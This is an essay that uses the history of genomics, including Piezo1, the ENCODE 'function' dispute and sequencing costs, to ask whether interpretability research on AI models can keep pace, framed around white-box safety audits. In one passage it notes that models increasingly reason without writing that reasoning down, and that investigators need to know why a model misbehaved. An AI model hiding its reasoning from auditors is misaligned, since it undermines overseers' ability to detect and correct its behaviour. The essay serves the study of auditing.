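# Will understanding of AI models keep pace with their scale? The evidence from genomics

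## The question, and the genetics and machine learning it needs

Genomics is the study of organisms' complete DNA. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained AI model and why it produces its outputs. Both fields study systems that nobody designed part by part. Evolution produced the genomes, and an automatic training process produced the models. In both fields, researchers can have a complete readout of a system while knowing little about what its parts do.

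If a system becomes easy to read out, does understanding follow, and how fast? Researchers have decades of experience with this question in genomics, but only a few years with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. The answer matters to anyone who has to judge whether a model is safe to release. Every leading AI lab now has a team that tries to work out what its own models are doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The same article quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of models at the AI company Anthropic, as saying "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". Such an audit is an examination meant to find dangerous abilities, or aims the developer did not intend. A white-box audit uses the model's internal activity or weights as well as its outputs, so how much assurance it can provide depends on how much of those internals anyone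 can explain.

### Genes, proteins and annotations

DNA is a long molecule made of four chemical units, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as the template for a product, usually a protein. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes and carry out most of a cell's functions, such as speeding up reactions or letting charged atoms through a membrane. Three letters of DNA specify one amino acid, so once we know the coding parts of a gene, a computer can translate them into the protein's amino acid sequence without any experiment.

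Sequencing gives only that order of letters, called the sequence. For the human genome, the sequence is a string of about three billion letters, with no indication of what any stretch of it does. An annotation is a statement attached to a gene or protein about what it does. The annotation gap is the difference between the number of genes or proteins that researchers have sequenced and the number whose function they know.

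Piezo1 is a protein found in many human tissues. SWISS-MODEL's *Q92508 (PIEZ1_HUMAN) Homo sapiens (Human)*, an entry in a library of protein structures, gives its length as 2,521 amino acids, so 7,563 letters of DNA are enough to specify it. Biologists had the sequence well before they knew the protein's function, and they gave the gene placeholder names. One of these, FAM38A, is short for "family with sequence similarity 38" and refers only to the sequence.

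The laboratory of the neuroscientist Ardem Patapoutian discovered the function of Fam38A in 2010. Many cells respond to a push with a small electric current, as charged atoms flow in through pores called ion channels, but nobody had a firm candidate for the channel responsible in vertebrates. Patapoutian's team chose a line of mouse tumour cells that produced a steady current when poked with a fine glass probe. They listed genes that were especially active in those cells and whose proteins were predicted by software to cross the membrane at least twice, as ion channels do. Then they silenced the genes one at a time and poked the cells again. They silenced 72 genes, according to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), and recorded from 807 cells. Silencing Fam38A sharply reduced the current. When the team put the gene into human kidney cells that lacked such a channel, a large current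 appeared. They renamed the gene Piezo1, after the Greek for pressure.

The sequence helped shorten the list of candidates, but researchers could not identify the right one from it, because Piezo1 does not resemble any ion channel studied before. The Nobel Assembly (2021), which awarded Patapoutian a share of that year's prize in medicine, called Piezo1 and its relative Piezo2 "an entirely novel class of ion channels".

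Databases now carry the result as text. *Piezo-type mechanosensitive ion channel component 1 (PIEZO1)*, a page from the French medical research institute Inserm, describes the protein as the pore-forming part of a channel that responds to mechanical force, and cites two papers for this. Later claims on the page are more tentative, such as that the protein "may contribute" to sensing pressure in the kidney. Even short annotations of famous proteins can contain mistakes. CNGB's *PIEZO1 piezo type mechanosensitive ion channel component 1*, the China National GeneBank's copy of a July 2015 summary from the main US gene database, is marked as reviewed and describes the working channel as a group of four identical copies. But of the six structures that SWISS-MODEL uses as templates for the protein, five are groups of three and one is a single chain.

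An experimental annotation is one based on a laboratory test of the annotated gene or protein itself. The 2010 screen, for example, silenced the mouse gene (whose protein is 2,547 amino acids long, according to the Mouse Genome Informatics database, MGI), so extending the finding to the human protein was at first an inference from similarity. Annotation transfer means copying the annotation of a studied protein to an unstudied one with a similar sequence, and software can do this millions of times.

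Transfer often works. Piezo2 resembles Piezo1 in sequence, and when Patapoutian's team tested it, they found that it is also a channel that opens under force. But its current fades faster than Piezo1's, and the sense of touch depends mainly on Piezo2. It would have been correct to copy "channel that opens under force" from Piezo1 to Piezo2, but not everything known about Piezo1. An annotation more specific than its evidence supports is called an overprediction.

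### Weights, neurons, features and circuits

A language model takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and predicts the next token by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. The numbers that stay the same from one text to the next are called weights, and there are often many billions of them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to improve the predictions.

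The trained model is a file, and anyone who holds it can read every weight exactly from the day training ends, whereas a genome can be read only after sequencing. For many commercial models only the developer holds the file, but other developers publish theirs. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, which accompanied a 2023 paper, says "We understand the math of the trained network exactly", but not why the mathematics produces the behaviour. Researchers can also run a model as often as they like, record everything and switch off any part. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many labs and universities, describes this as access that biological systems do not allow.

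The smallest part that people usually try to explain is the neuron. Despite the name it is a small piece of arithmetic. At each token the model holds a list of numbers, *x*, which its successive layers update. In the common design a neuron consists of three lists of weights, *g*, *u* and *w*, each as long as *x*. It first computes a single number, its activation:

*a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*)

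The dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results". SiLU is a function whose output is close to zero when its input is strongly negative and roughly equal to its input when the input is strongly positive. The first factor therefore works as a gate. When it is near zero, the neuron does almost nothing. Otherwise the neuron adds *a* × *w* to *x*, and later layers work with the changed list.

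One example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The lists in this model have 4,096 entries, so the neuron has 12,288 weights, all of them public. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it pushes the model towards the word "John" in two different settings, a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The activation is negative in both cases, so the neuron adds *w* with its sign reversed. An earlier project had automatically labelled the neuron based on when it activates, and that label does not include the word "John". The neuron's shared effect is easier to see from its output than from the two unrelated subjects it responds to.

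Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. The most famous example, in a model that classifies images, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition: a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over a pattern of many. A pattern of activity taken to stand for one concept is a feature. To find features, researchers train a second model, a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. In its basic form it turns the activity *x* into a much longer list *f*, then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

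*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*),  *x̂* = *Df* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* are weights that the autoencoder learns. Training penalises both the difference between *x* and *x̂* and the total size of the entries in *f*. The second penalty forces most entries to zero for any given *x*, in the hope that each remaining one stands for something a person can recognise. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a very small, one-layer language model.

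A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that jointly carry out one computation. Anthropic (2025) described its approach as finding the features first and then the circuits through which they interact. These computations can be odd. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small model that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It used a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers worked this out only afterwards, even though they had access to every weight throughout.

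A label is a short description of what a neuron or feature does, the counterpart of an annotation. Models have too many parts for people to label by hand, so researchers use automated labelling, in which one language model writes and scores the labels for another's parts. In a typical set-up, the labeller is given passages that strongly activate a neuron and proposes a description. A judge model then uses only the description to predict whether the neuron will fire on new text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) adds a harder test, in which a model has to write text that makes the neuron fire, working from the description alone.

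That testing belongs to the last of Sharkey and colleagues' three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe the parts, and validate the descriptions. They count a network as understood only if knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it. A system's explained share is the fraction of its parts or behaviour that has an explanation meeting a stated test, and the figure is meaningless without the test.

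### Forecasting from a past case

Reference-class forecasting starts with an estimate based on the record of similar past cases, then adjusts it for whatever is different this time. To predict how long a project will take, for example, a forecaster would start with how long similar projects took, rather than add up the steps in the plan. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the method in the 1970s to correct over-optimistic planning.

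Their corrected forecast is *m* + *r*(*p* − *m*), where *m* is the average of the past cases, *p* is the estimate from the plan, and *r* is a number from 0 to 1 for how well such plans have predicted results. Suppose a city's engineers expect a tram line to take four years, comparable lines took seven on average, and such plans have predicted results poorly, so *r* is 0.3. The forecast is then 7 + 0.3 × (4 − 7), or 6.1 years.

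Genomics cannot be used in that formula, because a single case has no spread from which to estimate *r*. It can still supply a rough time scale and a list of things that went wrong. That is more than any plan for understanding AI models offers, since none includes dates. The conclusion also depends heavily on the choice of case, and another history might suggest a different answer.

Researchers have compared deep learning with biology before. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, a self-described rough note, Olah (2021), one of the founders of interpretability research, argued that analogies with biology were underrated compared with the more popular ones with physics. Nobody appears to have published the full comparison with genomics as a forecast, so the argument has to rest on its own premises.

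### The argument in five premises

1. Reading out a system becomes cheap long before explaining it does.
2. Software fills the gap with labels, and many of these are unreliable.
3. A large part of the system remains unexplained for decades, despite steady work.
4. Large AI models resemble genomes in these respects.
5. So audits of models must work with partial understanding, and will have to for a long time.

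The first two can be checked directly on models, without help from biology. Reading the weights takes almost no effort, because the file already exists. On labels, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, even though those networks had learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish.) These cases show that the methods can produce false explanations, but not how often they do so on trained models.

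The third premise depends on the genomic record, because language models have not been around for decades. It also faces the strongest challenge of any of the premises. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for tangled neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Knowing each neuron's main job is also not enough to predict what the whole model will do. Still, a reader of the genomic record would not have expected such a large increase in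 three years, and it bears on the fourth premise as much as the third.

Large labs already act as if the fifth were true, though this supports it less than it seems to. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar move at Anthropic, away from a long-term programme of "fully understanding the mechanisms" and towards work likely to help safety within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency. Models increasingly reason without writing the reasoning down, and investigators need to know now why a model misbehaved. A team could postpone full understanding for these reasons and still think it achievable.

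The "must" in the fifth premise therefore holds for this year's audits regardless of the evidence from biology. The phrase "for a long time" depends on the third and fourth premises. If models differ from genomes in the ways that matter, auditors have no reason to plan around the decades that genomics took.

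## What it means to know what a part does

The third premise, that a large part of a system stays unexplained for decades, depends on what counts as an explanation. For example, published estimates of how much of the human genome is functional range from about 3% to 80%, mostly because researchers define "function" differently.

### Three meanings of "function"

Piezo1 illustrates all three. Its biochemical activity, which Patapoutian's team measured, is opening under force. Its causal role is what that activity contributes to a larger system. In red blood cells, for example, the channel helps control the cell's volume, and people with certain PIEZO1 mutations have red cells that lose too much water. Its selected effect is whatever the gene did that helped past animals leave more descendants, which explains why the gene is still there.

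*We simply cannot go on being so vague about 'function'* contrasts "what it does" with "why it is there", and quotes the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith on the heart. In his account, saying that the heart's function is to pump blood means that it evolved because it pumped blood. The heart also makes a thumping sound, but this effect is not a reason for having a heart.

Causal roles fall between the other two, and they depend on which larger system the researcher has in mind. For example, the sound of a heartbeat has a causal role in a medical examination. *Estimating the prevalence of functional exonic splice regulatory information* describes a case where the choice between causal roles and selected effects changes how many DNA letters count as functional. Cells cut and rejoin RNA, the working copy of a gene, before they use it, and some DNA letters help guide the cuts. If a mutation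 in one of these letters spoils some of the cuts but does too little harm for natural selection to remove it, the letter has a causal role but no selected effect.

### The ENCODE dispute

ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, is a public project to map every functional element in the human genome. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) reported 1,640 datasets covering 147 cell types, and assigned "biochemical functions for 80% of the genome". Only 1.22% of the genome codes for protein. Much of the press took the result as disproving the idea of "junk DNA", stretches that do nothing useful for the organism.

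The consortium counted as functional any stretch of DNA that encodes a product or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". Its laboratories looked for these signatures by sequencing the RNA in cells to see which DNA the cells had copied. They also mapped chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, and located the places where regulatory proteins attach. One signal in one type of cell was enough, and 80% of the genome met that standard. The share depends on which signals are accepted. RNA alone covered 62% of the genome, although most of that lay inside or near known genes, where cells copy long stretches and then cut them out of the RNA. On the consortium's most conservative evidence, which required either a protein's footprint on the DNA or a recognised binding pattern, the share was 8.5%.

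*On the Immortality of Television Sets* (Graur, Zheng, Price and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known reply. Mutations damage DNA in every generation, and a function lasts only if selection removes the damaged copies. Comparisons between species suggested that selection protects less than 10% of the genome. If 80% was functional, at least 70% had functions that no mutation could damage, which Graur and colleagues considered absurd.

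*On causal roles and selected effects* also identifies a mistake in the logic. Genes known to matter are copied into RNA and attract regulatory proteins, but it does not follow that all DNA with these properties matters. Cells are noisy, and some of this activity is accidental. For instance, a protein that recognises a particular sequence of six letters would find it by chance about once in every 4⁶ = 4,096 letters, or more than 700,000 times in three billion random letters. The biologist Michael Eisen, quoted in Discover's *ENCODE*, called the project's definition a "meaningless measure of functional significance".

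The lower estimates come from evolutionary conservation. Ponting (2023) explains in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* that species keep the DNA letters they need and gradually lose the others to mutation. Researchers therefore compare the genomes of many species to find positions that have changed less than they would by chance. The result depends on the threshold and the species they choose. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* compared 240 mammals and estimated that about 13% of the human genome is under some constraint, but only 3.53% passed its strict threshold. The researchers then used 43 primates to select another set of that size. Their overlap figure implies that slightly less than half of each set appeared in the other.

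*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* allowed for sequences that gain or lose importance as species diverge. Its model estimated that about 70 million constrained letters, over a quarter of the total, lie outside the genes, long RNAs and regulatory sites on the maps it used. Selection seems to be protecting these letters, but the maps don't show why. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* falls between the extremes and combined 22 kinds of biochemical and conservation evidence into one score.

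| What counts as functional | Share of the human genome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any RNA, histone or protein-binding signal in any cell type tested | 80.4% | ENCODE Project Consortium |
| The same, without RNA and broad histone regions | 44.2% | ENCODE Project Consortium |
| A combined score above 0.5 | 33.3% | *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* |
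| A binding footprint or a recognised binding pattern | 8.5% | ENCODE Project Consortium |
| Constraint today, allowing for gains and losses | 8.2% | *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* |
| Strict constraint across 240 mammals | 3.53% | *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* |

Mattick and Dinger (2013) defended ENCODE in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, calling the conservation argument circular. To judge whether a stretch of DNA has changed unusually slowly, researchers need a normal rate of change, which they often take from the remains of transposons, pieces of DNA that copied themselves around the genome. This assumes that the remains do nothing. If some of them do have functions, the normal rate is set too low and the method misses constrained DNA elsewhere. Mattick and Dinger also noted that regulatory DNA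 can change many of its letters and still work. The consortium itself had found signs of recent selection among humans in some elements that only primates have, which comparisons across mammals would miss.

These objections are good reasons to doubt that 3.53% is a ceiling, but they don't support a figure anywhere near 80%. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* gives a range of 3–15% from comparisons between species, and the methods that allow for fast-changing sequences produce estimates towards the top of that range.

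*The Case for Junk DNA* reviews another argument, which doesn't rely on comparing species. A child has roughly 70 new mutations. Suppose one in ten of the mutations in functional DNA is harmful. If 80% of the genome is functional, each child gets an average of *U* = 70 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 5.6 harmful mutations. In the simplest model, a couple then needs 2*e*^*U* children, or about 540, for two to survive selection. If 8% is functional, the couple needs between three and four. The model compares everyone with an imaginary person who has no harmful mutations. Geneticists disagree about how reliable that comparison is, so the result is better treated as a warning about the 80% figure than as an estimate.

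Graur and colleagues were right about selected effects, and the ENCODE consortium had measured biochemical activity. Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between "Function" and "Effect" in Genome Biology*, proposed saying that all genomic structures have effects and only some have functions. Kellis, Wold and colleagues, who included leading ENCODE members, treated biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence as complementary in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*. By the time of *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, the project's own definition required activity "with mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation", which is much closer to a causal role.

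### How gene databases record their evidence

Biologists have a better system for individual genes, a shared vocabulary for annotations called the Gene Ontology. It has separate terms for molecular functions, such as opening a channel, and biological processes, such as sensing touch. This distinction roughly matches the one between activities and causal roles. Each annotation also has an evidence code and a reference to its source.

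*A Literature Review of Gene Function Prediction by Modeling Gene Ontology* lists 21 evidence codes in four groups: experimental, computational, statements by authors, and judgements by curators, the specialists who maintain the database. IDA, "inferred from direct assay", means that an experiment measured the gene's product carrying out the function. IMP means that researchers inferred the function from a mutant, and IEP means that they inferred it from where or when the gene is active. ISS marks an inference from similar sequence or structure. IEA means that software made the annotation and no curator reviewed it. IEA matters a great deal because direct annotation covers only about a third of human proteins, according to Sandwalk's *The functions of human protein-coding genes* (2026).

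*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* warns against reading the codes as a ranking with experiments at the top. A mutant or a pattern of activity can suggest a function without establishing it. Nobody individually reviews the annotations from experiments on many genes at once, whereas experts check inferences from a gene's evolutionary family tree twice. An annotation's specificity also matters. *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024*, which describes a database for a small plant that laboratories study heavily, notes that IEA annotations tend to use more general terms than experimental ones. For example, there may be enough evidence to say that a protein binds a metal, but not that it transports zinc into the root.

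*Ten Quick Tips for Using the Gene Ontology* stresses that a missing annotation is not evidence that a gene lacks a function, because there are too few curators to keep up with the literature.

### A ladder for the parts of models

Researchers can ask four questions about a neuron, and a correct answer to one may leave the next wide open.

To find out what activates a part of a model, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages that activate that part most strongly. The biological counterpart is a record of the tissues in which a gene is active, the kind of evidence behind the Gene Ontology's IEP code (Inferred from Expression Pattern). ENCODE's broadest maps are similar, since they recorded biochemical activity at places in the genome, often without showing that it mattered.

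**What does it add to the output?** Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector": the text sets the activation *a*, and so how hard the neuron pushes and with which sign, but the line along which it pushes, *w*, never changes. To choose the next token, the model compares its final *x* with a stored list *v* for each token in its vocabulary. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the neuron's direct contribution to a token's score is

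*a* × (*w*·*v*)

This resembles a direct assay of a protein. It misses indirect effects, because later layers may react to what the neuron wrote.

**What changes when it is switched off?** Researchers set *a* to zero, run the model again and compare, much as Patapoutian's team silenced genes one at a time. A separate run for every neuron is expensive, so they often estimate the change from a gradient, which measures how the score *s* responds to a tiny change in *a*:

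*s*(*a*) − *s*(0) ≈ *a* × ∂*s*/∂*a*

One calculation can estimate how much every neuron affects the model's output, although the estimate can be badly off when the output does not change linearly with the neuron's activation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a gradient-based method that traces whole circuits through individual neurons. They found neurons to be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so a circuit need not involve an unmanageable number of neurons.

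Switching parts off also shows where a description can be incomplete. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on every pass, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. So a description that covers only a neuron's strong firings leaves out little on average, though the average could hide rare passages where a weak firing mattered.

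The effects of removing a part can be misleading evidence of its function. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* compares ENCODE's reasoning to saying that the function of a pedestrian hit by a car was to dent the bonnet. Without the pedestrian, there would be no dent. Likewise, removing a neuron can disturb a behaviour that the neuron does not normally help produce.

An account of what a part does should predict what happens on new inputs. When Tigges and colleagues ran the judge test on their descriptions, the judge was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that made a neuron fire. This test is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles the subject described. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off, substituted activations simulated from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the range where the neuron fires strongly,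 the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

Both results concern one neuron at a time, on text much like what researchers already have. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) revisits the original reasons for interpretability research, among them that models meet unexpected situations and that someone should anticipate problems before they happen. An account that holds only on familiar text is of limited use for anticipating such problems.

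This ladder has no step for selected effects because an auditor mostly needs to know what a part does now. The closest counterpart in a model would be the reason training gave a neuron its weights, which researchers could study if the developer had saved copies of the model during training.

### The John neuron, and two genes

Shone and Dunlap found a Llama neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author. If we ask only what makes it fire, it looks like a textbook polysemantic neuron, since hacking tools and scripture are unrelated. Its automated label, which never mentions John, could list the subjects accurately and still miss what they have in common.

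The neuron's output supplies the missing push towards "John", but only when its gate is open and the second factor in its activation is negative. Anyone who read the weights and assumed a positive activation would get the direction backwards.

Switching the neuron off would probably have a smaller effect. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Without this one, the score for "John" should drop on both prompts, but the model may well still answer correctly. Geneticists have the same problem with genes that have a close relative, because the relative can compensate when they disable one gene, and the animal seems fine.

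Two prompts cannot show whether a part "adds the word John" or "adds a common English first name". A tester could try new questions about John Lennon and John Keats, then some about Paul McCartney and the Gospel of Luke. If the first description is right, the part should push the model towards "John" on the first pair but not on the second.

A gene's effects can look just as unrelated. People who inherit two broken copies of the gene PAH and get no treatment may have intellectual disability, unusually pale hair and a musty smell. Listing these effects doesn't describe what the gene does. Its protein carries out a single reaction, which turns the amino acid phenylalanine into another, tyrosine. Here too, the direct action explains the effects. Without the reaction, phenylalanine builds up and harms the brain, some of it turns into a compound that smells, and the body makes less pigment.

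A part that really does have two jobs is a harder case. Ducks have a gene for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that cells use to handle sugar. The same protein, packed densely into the lens of the eye, helps to bend light. A biochemist who measured the enzyme would have a correct annotation with direct experimental support, but no reason to expect the protein to have a role in the eye. A full annotation has to list both jobs, because no single phrase covers them. Some neurons in AI models also have two jobs. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A rare mode is easy to miss because the sample may not include any passages that reveal it.

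### The levels of explanation

From here on, four names mark how far an explanation goes.

| Level | For a gene | For a neuron or feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Where and when it is active | Which text makes it fire |
| Action | What its product does directly | What it adds to the model's output |
| Dependence | What changes in the organism without it | What changes in the model's behaviour without it |
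| Prediction | What a new mutation or drug will do | When it will fire on new text, and with what effect |

They follow the order of the four questions, but research doesn't have to. Geneticists have often started with dependence, after noticing a mutant that looked odd, and then taken years to work out the part's action.

The level of a claim is separate from the evidence for it. "Opens under force" is an action-level claim about Piezo2 whether someone measured the current or copied the description of Piezo1, and readers can tell which only from the evidence code. Similarly, the neuron label "adds the word John" could come from a test in which researchers switched the neuron off, or from a language model's guess based on twenty passages.

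## What it costs to read a system and what it costs to explain it

Copying an annotation from Piezo1 to Piezo2 takes a moment of computer time, while measuring Piezo2's current takes months of skilled work. Both can produce the same database annotation, and the difference in effort helps explain why so many annotations are copies. The first premise is likewise that reading out a system becomes cheap long before explaining it does.

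### The price of a genome

NHGRI, the US National Human Genome Research Institute, tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funded from 2001 to 2022. In *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, who worked on those programmes, reprint the whole series. Sequencing a human genome cost $95,263,072 in September 2001 and $525 in May 2022, the last entry. The average halving time is the number of years divided by the number of halvings:

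20.7 ÷ log₂(95,263,072 ÷ 525) = 20.7 ÷ 17.5 ≈ 1.2 years

The average hides a very uneven history.

| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95,263,072 | $7,147,571 | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7,147,571 | $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to July 2015 | $7,743 | $1,363 | 18 months |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,363 | $525 | 5 years |

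The cost of sequencing a genome began to fall much faster in January 2008, when the centres changed machines. The old machines read DNA in pieces of 500–600 letters, using a chemistry that Frederick Sanger invented in the 1970s. The new ones read much shorter pieces, but millions of them at once. Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost fell 21-fold.

The raw cost of reading fell even faster, from $397.09 to $3.81 per million letters, or 104-fold. But the new machines read DNA in short pieces, which are harder to fit together, so NHGRI assumed they had to read each letter 30 times instead of six. This fivefold increase in reading reduced the saving from 104-fold to 21-fold.

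From 2015 the price of sequencing fell more slowly than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, would predict, but by then the slowdown hardly mattered. NHGRI's sequencing budget shrank from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020, according to *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* by Wetterstrand and LoTempio. Their production figures imply that the centres still read about 100,000 times as many DNA letters in the year to November 2020 as in the year to March 2003.

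### What the $525 leaves out

The figure of $525 per genome is an estimate. NHGRI took the centres' average cost of reading a million letters of DNA, whatever the species, and scaled it up to the size of a human genome. Human DNA didn't make up most of the centres' output until 2009. Before that, they often sequenced chickens, honeybees and sea urchins.

The estimate includes labour, chemicals, overheads and machines, with the price of each machine spread over three years. It excludes quality control, the development of new methods and nearly all analysis, such as finding where a person's DNA differs from other people's and working out whether the difference matters. Wetterstrand and LoTempio list automated and manual annotation among the activities the centres left out of their reported costs between 2004 and 2015. So the best-known cost curve in biology measures only the cost of reading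 DNA. The curve is also not adjusted for inflation, according to Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, so the real fall was somewhat larger.

Cheap sequencing also depends on an expensive reference genome. Software places each short piece by comparing it with the reference, which is why Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the "$1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment". The Human Genome Project produced that reference at a total cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, which includes mapping, early technology and several other species. The working draft of the human sequence cost about $300 million, and finishing it cost another $150 million. Assembling a high-quality genome without a reference requires longer pieces, and Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put the cost at around $20,000.

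Prices since 2022 come mainly from the companies that make the machines. Illumina's *Now that NGS is more affordable, how can we make it easier?* (2025) gives a price of about $200 per genome, down from $1,000 in 2015. Element Biosciences (2026) announced a machine that can sequence a genome for $100, and in October Ultima Genomics (2026) advertised a $60 genome. PacBio (2026), whose machines read longer pieces of DNA, lists a price of $345.

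The per-genome prices that manufacturers quote usually cover only the chemicals and assume a fully loaded machine, so they aren't comparable with NHGRI's figures. Element's machine costs $689,000. A laboratory that spread this over three years and sequenced 2,000 genomes a year would pay about $115 per genome for the machine alone. Customers pay still more, with Human Longevity (2026) charging the public $599 for a clinical-grade genome. Some of that pays for stricter quality standards and some is presumably profit, but reading the genome is probably a minor part of the price.

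### What it costs to find out what one protein does

Nobody seems to have kept a comparable series for the cost of finding a gene's function. The Piezo1 experiment gives some idea of the labour. It took 807 recordings, about 11 per gene, and each required someone to attach a fine glass tube to a single cell and poke the cell with a second tube. The experiment established the protein's direct function. A first structure of the whole channel followed in 2015, and research on its roles in the body continues.

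As a rough estimate, suppose one postdoctoral researcher takes three years to establish what a protein does, at $150,000 a year for salary, materials and overheads, or $450,000 in total. If that cost has stayed about the same, sequencing one genome in 2001 cost as much as 212 such projects. By 2022, one project cost as much as sequencing 857 genomes, and at $100 per genome it costs as much as sequencing 4,500.

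These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but that would make little difference to the comparison, because sequencing became about 180,000 times cheaper while the cost of three years of a trained person's time did not fall comparably.

About two-thirds of the roughly 20,000 human proteins lack direct annotation. Under the same assumptions, a first look at all of them would cost about $6 billion, at $450,000 each. That is not vastly more than the Human Genome Project cost after adjusting for inflation, and governments have paid for larger scientific projects. But funding alone wouldn't be enough to characterise all 13,000 proteins, because nobody knows what to measure for many of them.

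### Testing thousands of genes at once

Some experiments did become dramatically cheaper, mostly because researchers found ways to use sequencing machines to read the results.

A pooled CRISPR screen is the best example. CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place, using a short piece of RNA called a guide to find it. A typical set for human cells has about 76,000 guides, four for each of 19,000 genes. Researchers pack the guides into viruses and infect tens of millions of cells, so that most infected cells receive one guide and lose one gene. They let the cells grow for a few weeks, or treat them with a drug, and then sequence the guides in the survivors. If all four guides for a gene have become rare, cells without that gene probably grew badly.

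If the screen costs $20,000, a plausible figure for a laboratory that already has the equipment, each gene costs about a dollar. Patapoutian's team could not have used this shortcut without modifying it, because they could detect the loss of Piezo1 only as a missing current, measured one cell at a time, and not as a change in how many cells survived.

Deep mutational scanning applies the same idea to a single protein. Researchers make every version of the protein that differs from the normal one by a single amino acid. For Piezo1, with 2,521 positions and 19 alternatives at each, this would mean 47,899 versions. They put one version into each cell, apply a test that cells with a working protein pass more often, and sequence the DNA before and after. A common score for each version is

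*s* = log₂(*v*₁/*v*₀) − log₂(*w*₁/*w*₀)

where *v*₀ and *v*₁ are the number of times the machine reads that version before and after the test, and *w*₀ and *w*₁ are the same counts for the normal protein. Suppose a version drops from 800 reads to 100 while the normal protein goes from 10,000 to 20,000. Then *s* = −3 − 1 = −4, so the version did 16 times worse than the normal protein. At $50,000 for the whole experiment, each version would again cost about a dollar.

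Both methods have limits that the price per gene does not reflect. A CRISPR screen produces knowledge at the dependence level, and only for the property that researchers chose to measure. If they measure growth in a typical human cell line, they will see an effect for roughly one gene in ten. The other genes may matter a great deal in a kidney or a developing embryo, or a closely related gene may compensate for their loss. Deep mutational scanning needs a test that separates working proteins from broken ones, so researchers have to know something about the protein's function before they start. The method is very good at predicting what a new mutation will do to a protein they already partly understand.

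### The part that never got cheap

Cheap sequencing did lead directly to some explanations. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand describe how, from 2010, researchers could find the gene behind a rare inherited disease by comparing the protein-coding DNA of a few patients with that of people who didn't have the disease. This works because the responsible mutations have very strong effects, so nearly everyone with the disease has one and almost no healthy relative does. Sequencing tumours led to the discovery of nearly 300 genes that drive cancers. In both cases, natural mutations had already altered the genes and caused disease, so researchers could find the genes by sequencing DNA, without having to alter them in experiments.

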